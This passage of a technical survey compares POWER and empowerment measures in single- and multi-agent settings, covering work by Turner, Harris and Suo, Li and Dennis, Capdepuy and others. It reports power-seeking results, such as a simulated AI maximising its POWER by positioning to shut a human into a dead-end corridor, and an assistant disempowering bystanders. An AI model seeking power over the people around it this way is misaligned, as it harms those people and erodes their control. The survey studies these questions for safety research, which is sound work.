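which averages to the mutual information. In the noisy door example, the base-2 logarithm is 0.848 when the agent lands in the room it chose and −2.322 when it doesn't, and 0.9 × 0.848 − 0.1 × 2.322 is again 0.531.

The subtraction can leave an unknown constant in the estimate. Myers and colleagues use the estimate to train assistants that increase a person's effective empowerment, and the constant doesn't matter for this purpose because adding it to every score doesn't change which behaviour scores best. But it is an error for a researcher who wants to measure empowerment in bits. The experiments by Myers and colleagues also test the method's usefulness more than its accuracy. In one kitchen of the cooking game *Overcooked*, a simulated person earned an average reward of 91 with the trained assistant and 69 with an assistant that acted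 at random, but these figures don't show how close the estimates were to the true mutual information.

### Does effective empowerment predict reward?

Myers and colleagues also prove a link between effective empowerment $\mathcal{E}$ and the average reward $J$ that a person obtains over many possible goals:

$$\sqrt{\mathcal{E}} \;\leq\; \frac{\beta}{e}\, J$$

The result holds for $\gamma$ close enough to 1 if all ways of distributing reward over the states are equally likely, the person can eventually reach every state, and the person takes better actions more often than worse ones. The parameter $\beta$ controls how strongly the person favors better actions. The proof has two steps. First, the starting point stops mattering over a long enough horizon, so actions carry information about distant states only through what they reveal about the person's goal. Second, how much actions reveal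 about the goal is limited by how much the person gains from acting on it.

The inequality guarantees some reward when effective empowerment is high, but it doesn't rule out high reward when effective empowerment is low. The guarantee can also be weak. If $\beta$ is 10 and effective empowerment is 0.1 nats (0.14 bits), the theorem guarantees an average reward of only about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1.

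The theorem also depends on its assumptions. Suppose an agent knows which of two rooms it wants but confuses the doors, so it always enters the other one. Over many goals, its actions completely determine the room and the mutual information is 1 bit, the same as for an agent that always chooses correctly. With uniform rewards, however, it earns 1/3 on average instead of 2/3. The theorem excludes this agent by assuming that better actions are more likely, which may not be true of a trained agent. Song and colleagues nevertheless build on the theorem to propose effective empowerment as a proxy for an agent's general capability, and their estimator EELMA computes it from text.

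### Empowerment compared with POWER

In an appendix, Turner and colleagues argue that POWER captures control better than empowerment does. Their first objection is that the horizon $n$ is arbitrary. On the staircase from the previous section, where the agent must cross a landing before it can choose among three doors, empowerment is 0 bits at a horizon of one step and 1.58 bits at two. The two-door hall has 1 bit at both horizons, so it ranks above the staircase at one step and below it at two. But POWER's ranking also flips depending on the discount factor $\gamma$. If an agent's discount factor is unknown, a researcher has to choose a time scale with either measure.

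Their next objection, that empowerment may not converge as the horizon grows, is harder to dismiss. Suppose that two rooms lead off a hall, and each leads only back to the hall. An agent that starts in the hall can be in either room after an odd number of steps, so its empowerment is 1 bit. After an even number it must be back in the hall, so its empowerment is 0. POWER with uniform rewards does converge, to 7/12.

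Empowerment can also miss choices along the way. Suppose an agent passes through one of two waiting rooms and then stays in one of two final rooms. In one version, each waiting room leads to its own final room. In the other, both waiting rooms lead to both final rooms. Empowerment is 1 bit in both versions at every horizon, because it measures control over the state at a single moment. But the agent can pick the better waiting room and the better final room independently only in the second version, where its POWER at $\gamma = 0.5$ is 0.667, compared with 0.617 in the first.

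Turner and colleagues accept that measuring the information between actions and whole trajectories might fix such cases. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues do this, and also let the agent react to what it observes. In deterministic environments, their measure is the logarithm of the number of trajectories the agent can produce, so it is 1 bit for the first building and 2 bits for the second.

A deeper difference is that empowerment does not account for the value of outcomes. In an example by Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, a person has four possible goals and three steps to reach one. In one setting, the person can control only seven switches that are unrelated to any goal. They can flip one or none at each step, which gives $8^3$ trajectories, or 9 bits of empowerment. In the other setting, the switches are frozen and the person can reach any of the four goals, but empowerment is only 3.7 bits.

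The two measures can disagree even when every outcome is equally likely to be valuable. The table below includes the two situations from Tarsney's proof. In one, an agent rules out one of four rooms; in the other, it names a favourite room and reaches it half the time. POWER is calculated assuming that rewards are independent and uniformly distributed.

| Situation | Empowerment (bits) | POWER |
|---|---|---|
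| One door | 0 | 0.50 |
| Two doors, 10% error | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| Two reliable doors | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Ten reliable doors | 3.32 | 0.91 |
| Ruling out one of four rooms | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Naming a favourite among four rooms | 0.21 | 0.60 |

A 10 per cent error removes almost half of the empowerment that the second door provides, but only a fifth of the POWER. An agent that can rule out a room has twice the empowerment of one that can name a favourite, although both have the same POWER and hard-to-please agents do better by naming a favourite. Empowerment therefore isn't neutral between agents with different kinds of goals, even though its definition leaves goals out.

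Like POWER, empowerment doesn't measure the agent's competence, because it assumes the most informative choice of actions. An agent that never notices the second door gets the same POWER and empowerment scores as one that uses it well. Effective empowerment does depend on the agent's behavior, but that behavior reflects habit and the variety of the agent's goals as well as competence, as the example of the agent that always goes left shows.

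Empowerment, like POWER, depends on how the researcher describes the states. If she describes one room as 99 rooms with different wallpaper, each behind its own door, empowerment rises from 0 to 6.6 bits. Unlike POWER with bounded rewards, empowerment has no upper limit. It can be infinite in continuous environments, because an agent with perfect precision could encode any amount of information in its exact position. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) avoids infinite values by adding noise to the sensor. The sensor also determines which parts of the state count.

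Klyubin and colleagues measure empowerment at the agent's own sensor so that only control the agent can perceive counts. Turning a book's page with the left hand or the right counts as the same action if the sensor registers only the visible page, but as different actions if it also registers the hands. This choice also excludes some real effects, such as when a person makes a particular neuron in their brain fire. A neurosurgeon could observe the firing, but the person has no empowerment over it if they never perceive the result. Song and colleagues instead define empowerment over underlying states, to capture an agent's true influence.

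Empowerment also depends on what the agent knows before it acts. Suppose someone swaps the two rooms behind the doors half the time. If the agent can't tell whether they have been swapped, its choice of door doesn't change its chance of entering either room, so its empowerment is 0. A sign in the hall that shows the current arrangement raises its empowerment to 1 bit, although the doors and rooms are the same as before.

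## How does option value change when other agents act?

In the switch example, A's POWER depends on what B does, because both agents' switches determine which room A enters. If A knows that B always leaves its switch up, A can enter whichever room it prefers, and its POWER is 2/3, as with two reliable doors. If B tosses a coin to set its switch, A enters each room half the time whatever A does, and its POWER is 1/2. If B sees A's switch before setting its own, B alone decides which room A enters. A's POWER is then still 2/3 if B wants what A wants, but it falls to 1/3 if B always sends A to the worse room.

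| How B sets its switch | A's POWER |
|---|---|
| Always up, and A knows this | 0.67 |
| Up 80 per cent of the time, and A knows this | 0.60 |
| By tossing a coin | 0.50 |
| After A, to give A the better room | 0.67 |
| After A, for a goal unrelated to A's | 0.50 |
| After A, to give A the worse room | 0.33 |

The switches, the rooms and A's possible goals are the same in every row. In a shared environment, POWER is therefore undefined until the researcher specifies how the other agents behave. A high POWER value also doesn't show that the agent is in control, because A has the same POWER when it chooses its own room as when B chooses for it and happens to be helpful.

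### Why optimal value fails in games

A state in a stochastic game has no single optimal value, because the result of an agent's policy depends on the other agents' policies. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore defines an agent's value function only for a joint policy, which specifies how every agent acts.

Assuming that the agents play a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of policies in which no agent could do better by changing only its own, doesn't always settle an agent's POWER, because a game can have several equilibria that give the agent different values. Suppose B also cares which room A enters, with its own independent rewards for the two rooms, and neither agent knows the other's goal. In one equilibrium, B always leaves its switch up and A picks the room it prefers. B can't gain by changing its policy because it expects A's switch to be up half the time,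 so it can't change the odds of A entering either room. A's value is 2/3 on average and B's is 1/2. In another equilibrium, the roles are reversed. In a third, both agents set their switches by coin toss and average 1/2. An agent's POWER is therefore 2/3 or 1/2 depending on the equilibrium, which the rules of the game don't determine.

Turner decided that his first idea, measuring an agent's power by what it can achieve when all the other agents do their best to stop it, wasn't quite right. It treats every other agent as an enemy, which is not the case in most simulations.

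### Holding the other agents' strategies fixed

In *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games* (2021), Jacob Stavrianos and Alex Turner (writing as midco and TurnTrout) include the other agents' behaviour in the definition of POWER. In their example of a team project, you can expect the best possible result for whatever goal you have if your teammates carry out all your instructions, and the worst if they sabotage you. Usually your teammates have goals of their own, and the result you can expect is somewhere in between.

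Their formal setting is a *Bayesian game*. Each agent $i$ has a private type $t_i$, which fixes its goal, and everyone knows the distribution the types come from. All agents then act once, at the same time. A strategy $\sigma_i$ gives the probability of each action for each type, and $\sigma_{-i}$ stands for the strategies of everyone except $i$. If $f_i(t_i, a_i, \sigma_{-i})$ is the reward that agent $i$ expects from action $a_i$, then

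$$\text{POWER}(i,\sigma) = \mathbb{E}_{t_i}\left[\max_{a_i} f_i(t_i, a_i, \sigma_{-i})\right]$$

This is the single-agent idea with the other agents treated as part of the environment. In the second row of the table, A gets its preferred room 80 per cent of the time, so its POWER is 0.8 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1/3 = 0.60. An agent's strategy affects the POWER of others but not its own, because POWER measures what an agent could obtain by responding as well as possible.

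The definition covers only the first three rows, because in the others B acts after seeing what A did. Stavrianos and Turner planned to extend it to games with many steps, which a society simulation would require. In a comment on the post, Adam Shimi pointed out that the definition creates a new problem of working out the other agents' strategies. This is easier in a simulation than in most settings, because the researcher can rerun the other agents and observe them.

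Turner mentions a kind of power that the definition leaves out, the power to change another agent's strategy. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly tears off the steering wheel has fewer options, but forces the other to swerve. The definition misses this advantage because it holds the other driver's strategy fixed.

### What the constant-sum theorem says about competition

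Stavrianos and Turner prove one theorem about their measure. In a *constant-sum* game, the agents' rewards add up to the same number $c$ whatever happens, so one agent's gain is always a loss for others. For such games,

$$\sum_i \text{POWER}(i,\sigma) \;\geq\; c$$

and the two sides are equal exactly when the strategies form a Nash equilibrium. The proof is short. An agent's best response earns at least as much as the strategy it actually follows. What the agents actually earn adds up to $c$, so what they could earn by best responses adds up to at least $c$. The totals match only if every agent is already responding as well as it can.

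Suppose B's reward in the switch example is always 1 minus A's, so that $c = 1$, and both agents always leave their switches up. Each could exploit the other's habit and average 2/3, so total POWER is 4/3, although they could never both average 2/3 at once. If B starts tossing a coin, A's POWER drops to 1/2 and B's stays at 2/3. Once A tosses a coin too, both have 1/2 and the total is 1.

Turner expected total POWER to be constant in every such game, so at first he didn't believe the theorem. Daniel Kokotajlo, another commenter, objected to the implication that everyone has more power when everyone plays badly, and suggested using each agent's share of the total instead. Turner replied that forcing a varying total to be constant would be misleading. His reply is reasonable, but Kokotajlo's objection matters when researchers compare two simulations. An agent may have more POWER in one because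 the rules favour it, or only because its opponents are easier to exploit.

Stavrianos and Turner suggest, based on the theorem, that POWER becomes scarcer as agents get smarter. The theorem shows that total POWER is lowest at equilibrium, but an improvement in one agent's play can still raise it. Suppose B leaves its switch up 60 per cent of the time while A tosses a coin. A's POWER is 0.53 and B's is 0.50, for a total of 1.03. A then begins to exploit B's habit, which raises A's average reward from 0.50 to 0.53 but makes its switch depend on its goal. B knows that goal, because it is the opposite of B's own, so B could send A to the worse room every time. B's POWER therefore rises to 0.67 and the total to 1.20.

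The theorem also assumes that agents' goals are completely opposed, so it gives little evidence about whether agents with ordinary goals will compete for power. Stavrianos and Turner conjecture a more general principle of "power-scarcity": when one agent gains POWER, another tends to lose some. At the opposite extreme, where all agents have identical rewards, they suspect that no change in the others' behaviour could give any agent more POWER. As stated, this can't be right for every equilibrium. If A and B want the same room but both toss coins, neither can do better by changing alone, and each has a POWER of 1/2 instead of the 2/3 they would have if they coordinated.

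A follow-up, *Game theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility*, looks for a scale of alignment between the two extremes that would predict how scarce POWER is. One candidate is the covariance of the agents' rewards, but this is zero whenever the agents act without randomness, even if they want exactly the same things. The post develops a better candidate, which compares the highest total reward the agents could reach jointly to the sum of each agent's highest possible reward. The two are equal when all agents have identical rewards, and a larger gap means less alignment. The post does not establish how this gap relates to POWER.

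### An AI that learns after the human

Another way to avoid choosing among equilibria is to fix the order in which agents learn. Harris and Suo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, do this for a human and a powerful AI. Harris is a co-founder of Gladstone AI, where they did the work. They assume that the AI learns so much faster than the human that, from its point of view, the human stands still. Their procedure has four steps:

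1. Draw a pair of reward functions, $R_H$ for the human and $R_{AI}$ for the AI, from a joint distribution.
2. Find the human's optimal policy $\pi_H$ while the AI follows a fixed starting policy. In the experiments, the AI chooses among its actions at random at this stage.
3. Freeze the human's policy and find the AI's optimal policy $\pi_{AI}$ against it.
4. Let both policies run together and record what each agent obtains from each state.

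The researcher repeats this for many pairs of reward functions and averages the results:

$$\text{POWER}_H(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\left[V_H^{\pi_H}(s \mid \gamma, \pi_{AI}) - R_H(s)\right]$$

$$\text{POWER}_{AI}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\left[V_{AI}^{\pi_{AI}}(s \mid \gamma, \pi_H) - R_{AI}(s)\right]$$

The formulas for the AI's and the human's POWER look alike but measure different things. The AI's policy is the best response to the human's, so the AI's POWER is what it could obtain. The human's policy was optimal before the AI learned but may be a poor one afterwards, so the human's POWER is what a human who never adapts would obtain.

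Harris and Suo's definition of POWER can give a very different value from Stavrianos and Turner's. Suppose A is the human and B is the AI, their goals are opposed, and B always leaves its switch up at first. A learns to set its own switch so that it enters the room it prefers. B then learns to leave its switch down, and A, which no longer learns, enters the worse room every time. A's POWER is 1/3 under Harris and Suo's definition. It is 2/3 under Stavrianos and Turner's, because A could enter the better room every time by responding to B's new setting.

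POWER also depends on the starting policy. If B begins by tossing a coin, both positions of A's switch are equally good. Harris and Suo's procedure breaks such ties at random, so A also tosses a coin. B then can't steer A anywhere, and both have a POWER of 1/2 even if they want the same room. If B begins with its switch always up, two agents with identical goals each have a POWER of 2/3. Harris and Suo acknowledge that the starting policy can have a large effect, but they used a random one in all their multi-agent experiments.

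### Results on a grid and in a maze

The first experiments used two agents on a three-by-three grid. Each agent can stay put or move to a neighbouring cell, and both may occupy the same cell, giving 81 joint states. A goal assigns each joint state a reward drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1.

When the two agents had identical goals, they had the same POWER in every state. The human benefited more from the AI's freedom of movement than from its own. The human's POWER was 0.921 when the AI was in the centre and the human was in a corner, but 0.914 when they swapped places.

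When the goals were independent, the human had the most POWER when it was in the centre and the AI was in a corner. The AI's POWER hardly depended on where the human stood, because the AI could exploit the human's fixed policy almost perfectly. Across the 81 states, the correlation between the two agents' POWER was about −0.5, so positions that were good for one tended to be bad for the other. *Summary of the sequence* concludes more generally that agents with unrelated final goals tend to have conflicting instrumental goals by default.

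The agents conflict even though neither can obstruct the other on the grid, because the experiment assigns rewards to joint states, so each agent's goal depends partly on where the other stands. If each agent cared only about its own cell, the other's position would make no difference to its POWER, and the correlation would be exactly zero. The experiment therefore shows conflict between agents whose goals concern the same things and differ at random, but it doesn't show that agents with separate concerns will conflict.

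Harris and Suo also tested how similar the goals must be to remove the conflict. They gave the agents identical goals with probability $\beta$ and independent goals otherwise, which makes $\beta$ the correlation between their rewards. The correlation between their POWER rose from −0.5 and reached zero at a $\beta$ of about 0.2. With this method of mixing goals, an agent's POWER in each state is a weighted average of its POWER under identical goals and its POWER under independent goals. Another method could give a different threshold for the same grid.

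The reward correlation is also a poor measure of alignment, as Harris and Suo concede. Suppose there are 100 rooms. A human and an AI assign the same rewards to 99 of them, from 0.01 to 0.99 in equal steps, but the last room is worth 0 to the human and 1 to the AI. The correlation is 0.94, yet an AI that can choose any room for both of them will take the human to the room the human values least.

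A second set of experiments placed two agents with independent goals in a maze of 31 cells. The agents could share a cell in one version (961 joint states) but not in the other (930 joint states), where one agent could block the other's path. The table shows the correlation between the two agents' POWER.

| Agents | Can share a cell | Block each other |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted ($\gamma = 0.1$) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
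| Far-sighted ($\gamma = 0.99$) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

Preventing agents from sharing a cell reduced the conflict between short-sighted agents. Agents standing next to each other then restrict each other, so both do better when they keep apart. In one state where the AI stands beside the human in a corridor, the human's POWER was 0.680 when they could share a cell and 0.640 when they could not.

For far-sighted agents, blocking made the conflict worse. The AI had its highest POWER when the human was inside the dead-end corridor at the top right of the maze and the AI was close enough to shut the human in. The human's POWER in those states was low. Harris and Suo add, without giving data, that this pattern appeared rather suddenly once the discount factor rose above about 0.9. The two versions with blocking have the same correlation of −0.45 for quite different reasons, which can be seen only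 in the values for individual states.

Gladstone AI released the code as POWERplay, an open-source Python toolkit. Users can define an environment and the agents' policies, compute POWER for one agent or for this human-and-AI arrangement, and reproduce the published figures. This makes it easy to check, for example, how much a different starting policy changes the results.

The assumption about learning speeds is the main obstacle to using the measure elsewhere. Harris and Suo accept that the measure is of little use for players of similar ability, such as two chess players, or for agents that know little of each other's policies. In most society simulations, the agents run similar models and adapt to one another at the same time, so there is no obvious reason to freeze one before the other. Stavrianos and Turner's definition suits these simulations better because it treats all agents alike,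 but it must still be extended to many rounds.

### How much one agent can take from another

POWER in a shared environment includes the effects of other agents without showing how much any one of them contributes. Li and Dennis (2023), in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, measure this for each pair of agents. Agent $j$'s power over agent $i$ is the amount by which $j$ could reduce $i$'s expected reward by acting against it for a single step:

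$$\text{power}(i,j \mid s,\pi) = Q_i(s,\pi) - \min_{a_j} Q_i(s, a_j, \pi)$$

Here $Q_i(s,\pi)$ is what agent $i$ can expect from state $s$ if everyone follows their usual policies $\pi$. In the second term, $j$ takes the action $a_j$ that is worst for $i$, and everyone follows their usual policies after that step. The measure concerns one goal of agent $i$, whereas POWER averages over many.

In the switch example, suppose B always leaves its switch up and A sets its own to reach its preferred room. If B flips its switch after A has chosen, A ends up in the other room. Averaged over A's possible goals, B's power over A is 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. If A instead sets its switch by tossing a coin, B's power over A is 0, because the position of B's switch doesn't change A's expected result. This protects A from B, but A can then expect no more than 1/2 on average.

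The measure counts only how much worse $j$ could make things for $i$. If all of $j$'s actions reduce $i$'s reward by ten points, $j$ has no power over $i$, because the loss is unavoidable. The measure also assigns no power to an agent that is already doing as much harm as it can, which is less plausible. For example, if B sees A's switch and always sends A to the worse room, the formula gives 0 because B could not reduce A's reward any further. A researcher looking for agents that dominate others in a simulation should therefore also compute what $i$ would get if $j$ acted in $i$'s favour. In this example, the difference in A's reward between B's most helpful and most harmful actions is 1/3, however B behaves.

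Li and Dennis want a measure of power that agents can learn to limit, so that a team does not collapse when one member fails or turns hostile. They don't claim that their measure is the right definition of power. In their Attack-Defense game, a player who chooses X earns 3 points, or nothing if the other player chooses Z. A player who chooses Y earns 2 points whatever the other player does. Choosing X therefore gives the other player a power of 3 over the chooser, while choosing Y gives the other player none. Li and Dennis multiply this power by a weight $\lambda$ and subtract the result from the reward. X is then worth $3 - 3\lambda$ and Y is worth 2, so a player should choose Y once $\lambda$ exceeds 1/3.

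In longer games, the penalty applies in every state the agents might reach. If it applied only at the start, it would give agents no reason to protect themselves after a first betrayal, when they most need to. Li and Dennis prove that an equilibrium always exists when agents weigh reward against power in this way. Nash's theorem doesn't cover this case directly because the penalty depends on the agents' policies, so Li and Dennis use an equivalent game in which an adversary sometimes takes control of one agent's teammate for a single step.

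Two methods train agents to limit a teammate's power over them. Sample-based power regularization (SBPR) occasionally replaces a teammate's action with a hostile one during training. Power regularization via intrinsic motivation (PRIM) computes the teammate's power at every step and subtracts it from the reward. The main tests compare the methods in a version of the cooking game *Overcooked* with two cooks, one who can reach only onions and the other only tomatoes. Each has a distant pot of its own, and they share a closer one in the middle. In the time allowed, they can make nine soups if one of them uses the shared pot and eight if both use their own. But whoever uses the shared pot depends on the other cook, who can spoil the soup by adding the wrong ingredient.

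In a more dangerous version, the ingredients are chemicals, and mixing them causes an explosion with a penalty of 100,000 points. The weight $\lambda$ was 0.25 in the kitchen and 0.0001 in the version with explosions. The table gives averages over five training runs. The last two columns show how much power the other cook had over each of them.

| Version and training | Reward | Power over first cook | Power over second cook |
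|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen, reward only | 104.9 | 217 | 204 |
| Kitchen, SBPR | 94.2 | 118 | 71 |
| Kitchen, PRIM | 94.4 | 86 | 77 |
| Explosions, reward only | 104.7 | 139,950 | 242,364 |
| Explosions, SBPR | 105.0 | 297,351 | 78,370 |
| Explosions, PRIM | 94.2 | 138 | 132 |

In the kitchen, PRIM reduced the cooks' power over each other by about 60 per cent and their reward by 10 per cent, close to the loss from making eight soups instead of nine. In the version with explosions, PRIM removed almost all of the power with a similar loss of reward. SBPR didn't, probably because a hostile action that occurs once in 10,000 steps gives the agents too few examples to learn from. In both versions, the agents trained only for reward scored higher than those trained with PRIM because no teammate turned hostile while they worked, so reward alone would not have revealed the danger.

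These experiments involved only two agents with the same reward, although the theory also covers agents with different goals. When there are more than two, Li and Dennis average each other agent's power over a given agent, which could hide a single dominant one. In the king game, for example, averaging over the three other players would understate the king's power over a player by mixing it with the much smaller power of the rest. The restriction to one step also matters because an agent may need several moves to trap another, as the AI did in the maze.

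To compute the measure, a researcher must be able to return to the same state and try each of the other agent's actions. A cook has only six actions, but trying each one and playing the game to the end was so slow that Li and Dennis did it only once every several hundred training iterations. For the training itself, they used a learned adversary to pick the harmful action and a learned value function to estimate the result.

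## How does empowerment change when other agents act?

A's empowerment in the switch example depends on how B sets its switch and whether A can see it first. If B always leaves its switch up, A's switch determines the room and A has 1 bit, as with two reliable doors. If B sets its switch by tossing a coin and A can't see the result, both rooms are equally likely whatever A does, so A has 0 bits. If A sees B's switch before setting its own, A has 1 bit again, because it knows which setting leads to which room.

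If B moves last, A's empowerment depends on what B responds to. Suppose B knows which room A wants and picks a room regardless of how A has set its switch. A then has 0 bits, whether B always gives it the room it wants or always the other one. But suppose B doesn't know what A wants and treats A's switch as a request, with up meaning room 1 and down meaning room 2. A then has 1 bit. It would also have 1 bit if B always did the opposite, because A could ask for the room it didn't want.

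| How B sets its switch | A's empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|
| Always up | 1 |
| Up 80 per cent of the time, unseen by A | 0.28 |
| By tossing a coin, unseen by A | 0 |
| By tossing a coin, and A sees the result first | 1 |
| After A, to give A the room it wants | 0 |
| After A, to give A the room it doesn't want | 0 |
| After A, treating A's switch as a request | 1 |

An agent can therefore have high POWER and no empowerment when another agent serves it well. If B knows A's wishes and fulfils them, A's POWER is still 2/3, but A's actions make no difference.

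A's lack of control might not show up in a log of such a simulation. Suppose A sets its switch up when it wants room 1 and down when it wants room 2, and B gives it the right room every time. Over many runs, with the two goals equally common, the switch predicts the room perfectly and the mutual information between them is 1 bit. But flipping the switch wouldn't change the room, because both follow from A's goal. To measure A's control, a researcher has to set the switch independently of the goal and see whether the room changes.

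### Noise, context or team

To calculate an agent's empowerment in a shared environment, a researcher can treat the other agents in three ways. She can treat them as noise, averaging over what they might do:

$$p(s' \mid a) = \sum_b \pi_B(b)\, p(s' \mid a, b)$$

Averaging over the other agents' actions gives an ordinary channel from agent A's action to the later state, and the capacity of that channel is A's empowerment. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues average over a robot's actions in this way to get the channel for a person acting alongside it.

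A researcher can also treat the other agents' actions as context available to A before it acts. She then calculates A's capacity separately for each of B's actions and averages the results. Or she can treat all the agents as a team and calculate the capacity from their joint action to the later state.

The choice changes each agent's empowerment in the switch example. Suppose both agents choose their settings by tossing coins. Each has 0 bits if the other counts as noise, and 1 bit if it knows the other's setting. The team also has 1 bit, because there are only two rooms. The individual figures therefore add up to 0 or 2 bits, not the team's 1, so a researcher shouldn't add up agents' empowerment to get the group's.

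### When agents gain by coordinating

Capdepuy (2010), in *Informational Principles of Perception-Action Loops and Collective Behaviours*, studied pairs of agents that act at the same moment, with two actions each. He found that coordination helps the team in some environments but not others. If each agent controls a separate part of the outcome, coordination only makes their actions redundant. Coordination does help if each agent presses one of two buttons, and the outcome matches the button when they press the same one and is random otherwise. The team's capacity is then 0.5 bits if the agents choose independently and 1 bit if they always choose the same button as each other. In a numerical search of environments with four outcomes, coordination never more than doubled the team's capacity. Capdepuy conjectured that it never can, but he couldn't prove it.

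The switch example, which Capdepuy studied in an equivalent form, falls in between. The team has 1 bit with or without coordination, but coordination lets the agents share it. If both see the same coin toss, B can keep its switch still on heads while A controls the room, and they can swap roles on tails. Each agent then controls the room half the time, which gives it 0.5 bits on average. Without a shared signal, they do best on equal terms when each leaves its switch in one position about 88 per cent of the time, which gives each agent only about 0.21 bits.

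In the environments Capdepuy tested, a shared signal never raised the highest total that the two agents could achieve separately. This changes when the environment has a memory, because agents can then help each other reach states with more empowerment. In one of his simulations, two agents climb a mountain with six levels. An agent has the most empowerment at the top, because it can climb down to any level from there. An attempt to climb up a level succeeds only 10 per cent of the time when the climber is alone, but 70 per cent of the time with help from a climber just above.

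Climbers that acted at random had about 0.05 bits each. Capdepuy then searched for better policies. When he improved each climber's policy in turn to raise its own empowerment, the search cycled through solutions such as 0.66 and 1.10 bits each. When he improved both policies to raise the sum of their empowerment, most searches reached 1.55 bits per climber, and the climbers coordinated closely. The measure covered only one step, and he suggests that this may have been too short for the selfish climbers to see the benefit of helping.

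Agents in a crowd also ended up with less empowerment when each pursued only its own. In another of Capdepuy's experiments, a thousand agents moved around a grid, each towards positions that had offered more empowerment in the past. They ended up with 0.53 to 0.60 bits each, compared with 0.40 bits in an unorganised crowd. Behaviour evolved for the whole group's empowerment had achieved 1.38 bits with the same sensor. Agents that move to better positions can box each other in.

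In *Maximization of Potential Information Flow as a Universal Utility for Collective Behaviour* (2007), Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv studied what two agents need in order to benefit from each other's presence. They placed the agents on an eight-by-eight grid whose edges wrap around. They varied how much the agents obstructed each other, by changing their shapes, and how much each could sense of the other's position. Empowerment rose only when the agents both obstructed each other and had information about each other. It fell again when the agents were very large, because they could hardly move.

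Obstruction can increase control partly because the experiment measured "blind" empowerment, which assumes that the agent doesn't know where it starts. On an empty grid that wraps around, every position is then equally likely after any move, so the agent's choice of move carries no information about where it ends up. Obstacles break this symmetry. In his thesis, Capdepuy found that agents that knew more about their starting situation did better with more freedom. The 2007 result therefore doesn't show that agents in a simulation gain from constraints they can already see.

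### Other agents as interference

These studies list every action and every state, which soon becomes impossible. If 125 agents have five actions each, there are about $10^{87}$ joint actions. Shah, Polani and colleagues, in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, avoid the list by approximating the effects of actions with straight lines. Their method applies to agents that move continuously, such as robots, and has four steps:

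1. Predict what would happen over the horizon if no agent acted.
2. Calculate how much a small push by each agent $m$ would change the later state of each agent $n$. These sensitivities form a matrix $F^{(n,m)}$ for each pair, including each agent's effect on itself.
3. For each agent, treat its own pushes as the signal and the effects of all the others' pushes as interference, added to the noise of its sensor.
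4. Update each agent's distribution of pushes to maximise its own information while the others' distributions stay fixed, and repeat for all agents until nothing changes.

If an agent can push in only one direction, its empowerment in bits is

$$\mathfrak{E} = \frac{1}{2}\log_2\left(1 + \frac{\text{signal}}{\text{noise} + \text{interference}}\right)$$

With a signal strength of 3, noise of 1 and no interference, this is 1 bit. Interference of 2 reduces it to 0.5 bits.

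With several directions, the agent has to divide a limited amount of power among them. It uses an algorithm called *water-filling*, so named because water poured into a vessel with an uneven floor collects where the floor is lowest. Suppose an agent has 4 units of power and two equally responsive directions, with noise of 1 and 3. The water level settles at 4, so the agent puts 3 units into the quieter direction and 1 into the noisier one, for an empowerment of 1.21 bits. If another agent's actions raise the noise in the first direction from 1 to 5, the level rises to 6. The agent then puts 1 unit into that direction and 3 into the other, and its empowerment falls to 0.63 bits. This shift changes the interference that the other agent receives, so the updates have to continue until the allocations stop changing.

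The result is a Nash equilibrium in which each agent's payoff is its own empowerment. Shah and colleagues cite conditions under which there is exactly one such equilibrium and the updates always converge to it. Without such conditions, there may be more than one. In the switch example, the three equilibria from the previous section are also equilibria for empowerment. One gives 1 bit to A alone, one gives 1 bit to B alone, and one gives none to either.

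The computation needed for each round of updates grows with the square of the number of agents, since every agent can interfere with every other. For example, 125 agents form 15,500 ordered pairs. In practice, most pairs hardly matter. In the flock that Shah and colleagues simulated, agents in the nearest distance band affected each other about 700 times as much as those in the next band, so a program could ignore distant pairs.

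### Two pendulums and a flock

Shah and colleagues tested the method on agents that choose their actions to increase empowerment. In one experiment, an elastic tendon connected the tips of two pendulums. Each agent could turn its own pendulum at the hinge, and its empowerment measured its control over that pendulum's angle. When one agent was much stronger, it tended to hold its pendulum upright and use the tendon to keep the weaker agent's pendulum down. When the two had similar strength, both pendulums could stand upright together. Each agent then generally had less empowerment than a dominant agent in an unequal pair.

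One agent then acted to increase the other's empowerment instead of its own. The other pendulum stood upright at many strengths where it couldn't before, and a stronger helper widened this range. The helper's objective was the other agent's control over its own angle, not the helper's control over the other agent.

The larger experiment simulated a flock of 125 agents that tend to turn in the same direction as their neighbours. When the agents followed only this tendency, the flock aligned and average empowerment fell steadily, because an agent surrounded by aligned neighbours has little influence over its own heading. When each agent also steered to increase its own empowerment, the flock split into two streams moving in opposite directions, and average empowerment stayed much higher. In a flock of 100 with one leader, where all the other agents acted to increase the leader's empowerment,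 those agents aligned with each other and the leader moved in the opposite direction.

These experiments show what agents do when they maximise this estimate. Researchers could also use the estimate only to measure how much control each member of a group keeps over time. In the unsteered flock, they would see that reaching a consensus reduces individual control, which they could not detect by measuring agreement alone.

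### Why the method does not carry over to text

The method depends on pushes that can be made as small as one likes, with effects that shrink in proportion. This is possible when pushing a pendulum at its hinge, but not when sending a message. No message lies halfway between "buy" and "sell", and adding the word "not" to an offer can reverse everything that follows. Other agents may react strongly even to silence, so there is no neutral baseline around which to draw the straight lines. The method also needs the derivative of the rule that turns actions into later states. In a society simulation, that rule includes other language models choosing words at random from their predicted probabilities.

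Converting messages into lists of numbers doesn't remove the difficulty, because a point midway between two lists may not correspond to any sentence an agent could send. Researchers can still treat other agents as interference by restarting a simulation several times with the same message and letting the other agents' responses vary. However, they then have to estimate the information from samples instead of calculating it from sensitivities.

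### Bystanders

An agent can lose empowerment because a second agent is helping a third. For example, an AI scheduler that keeps booking scarce meeting rooms for a manager leaves the manager's colleagues less able to arrange their own work. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, study this in an environment with an assistant, a user and a bystander. They define the bystander's disempowerment as

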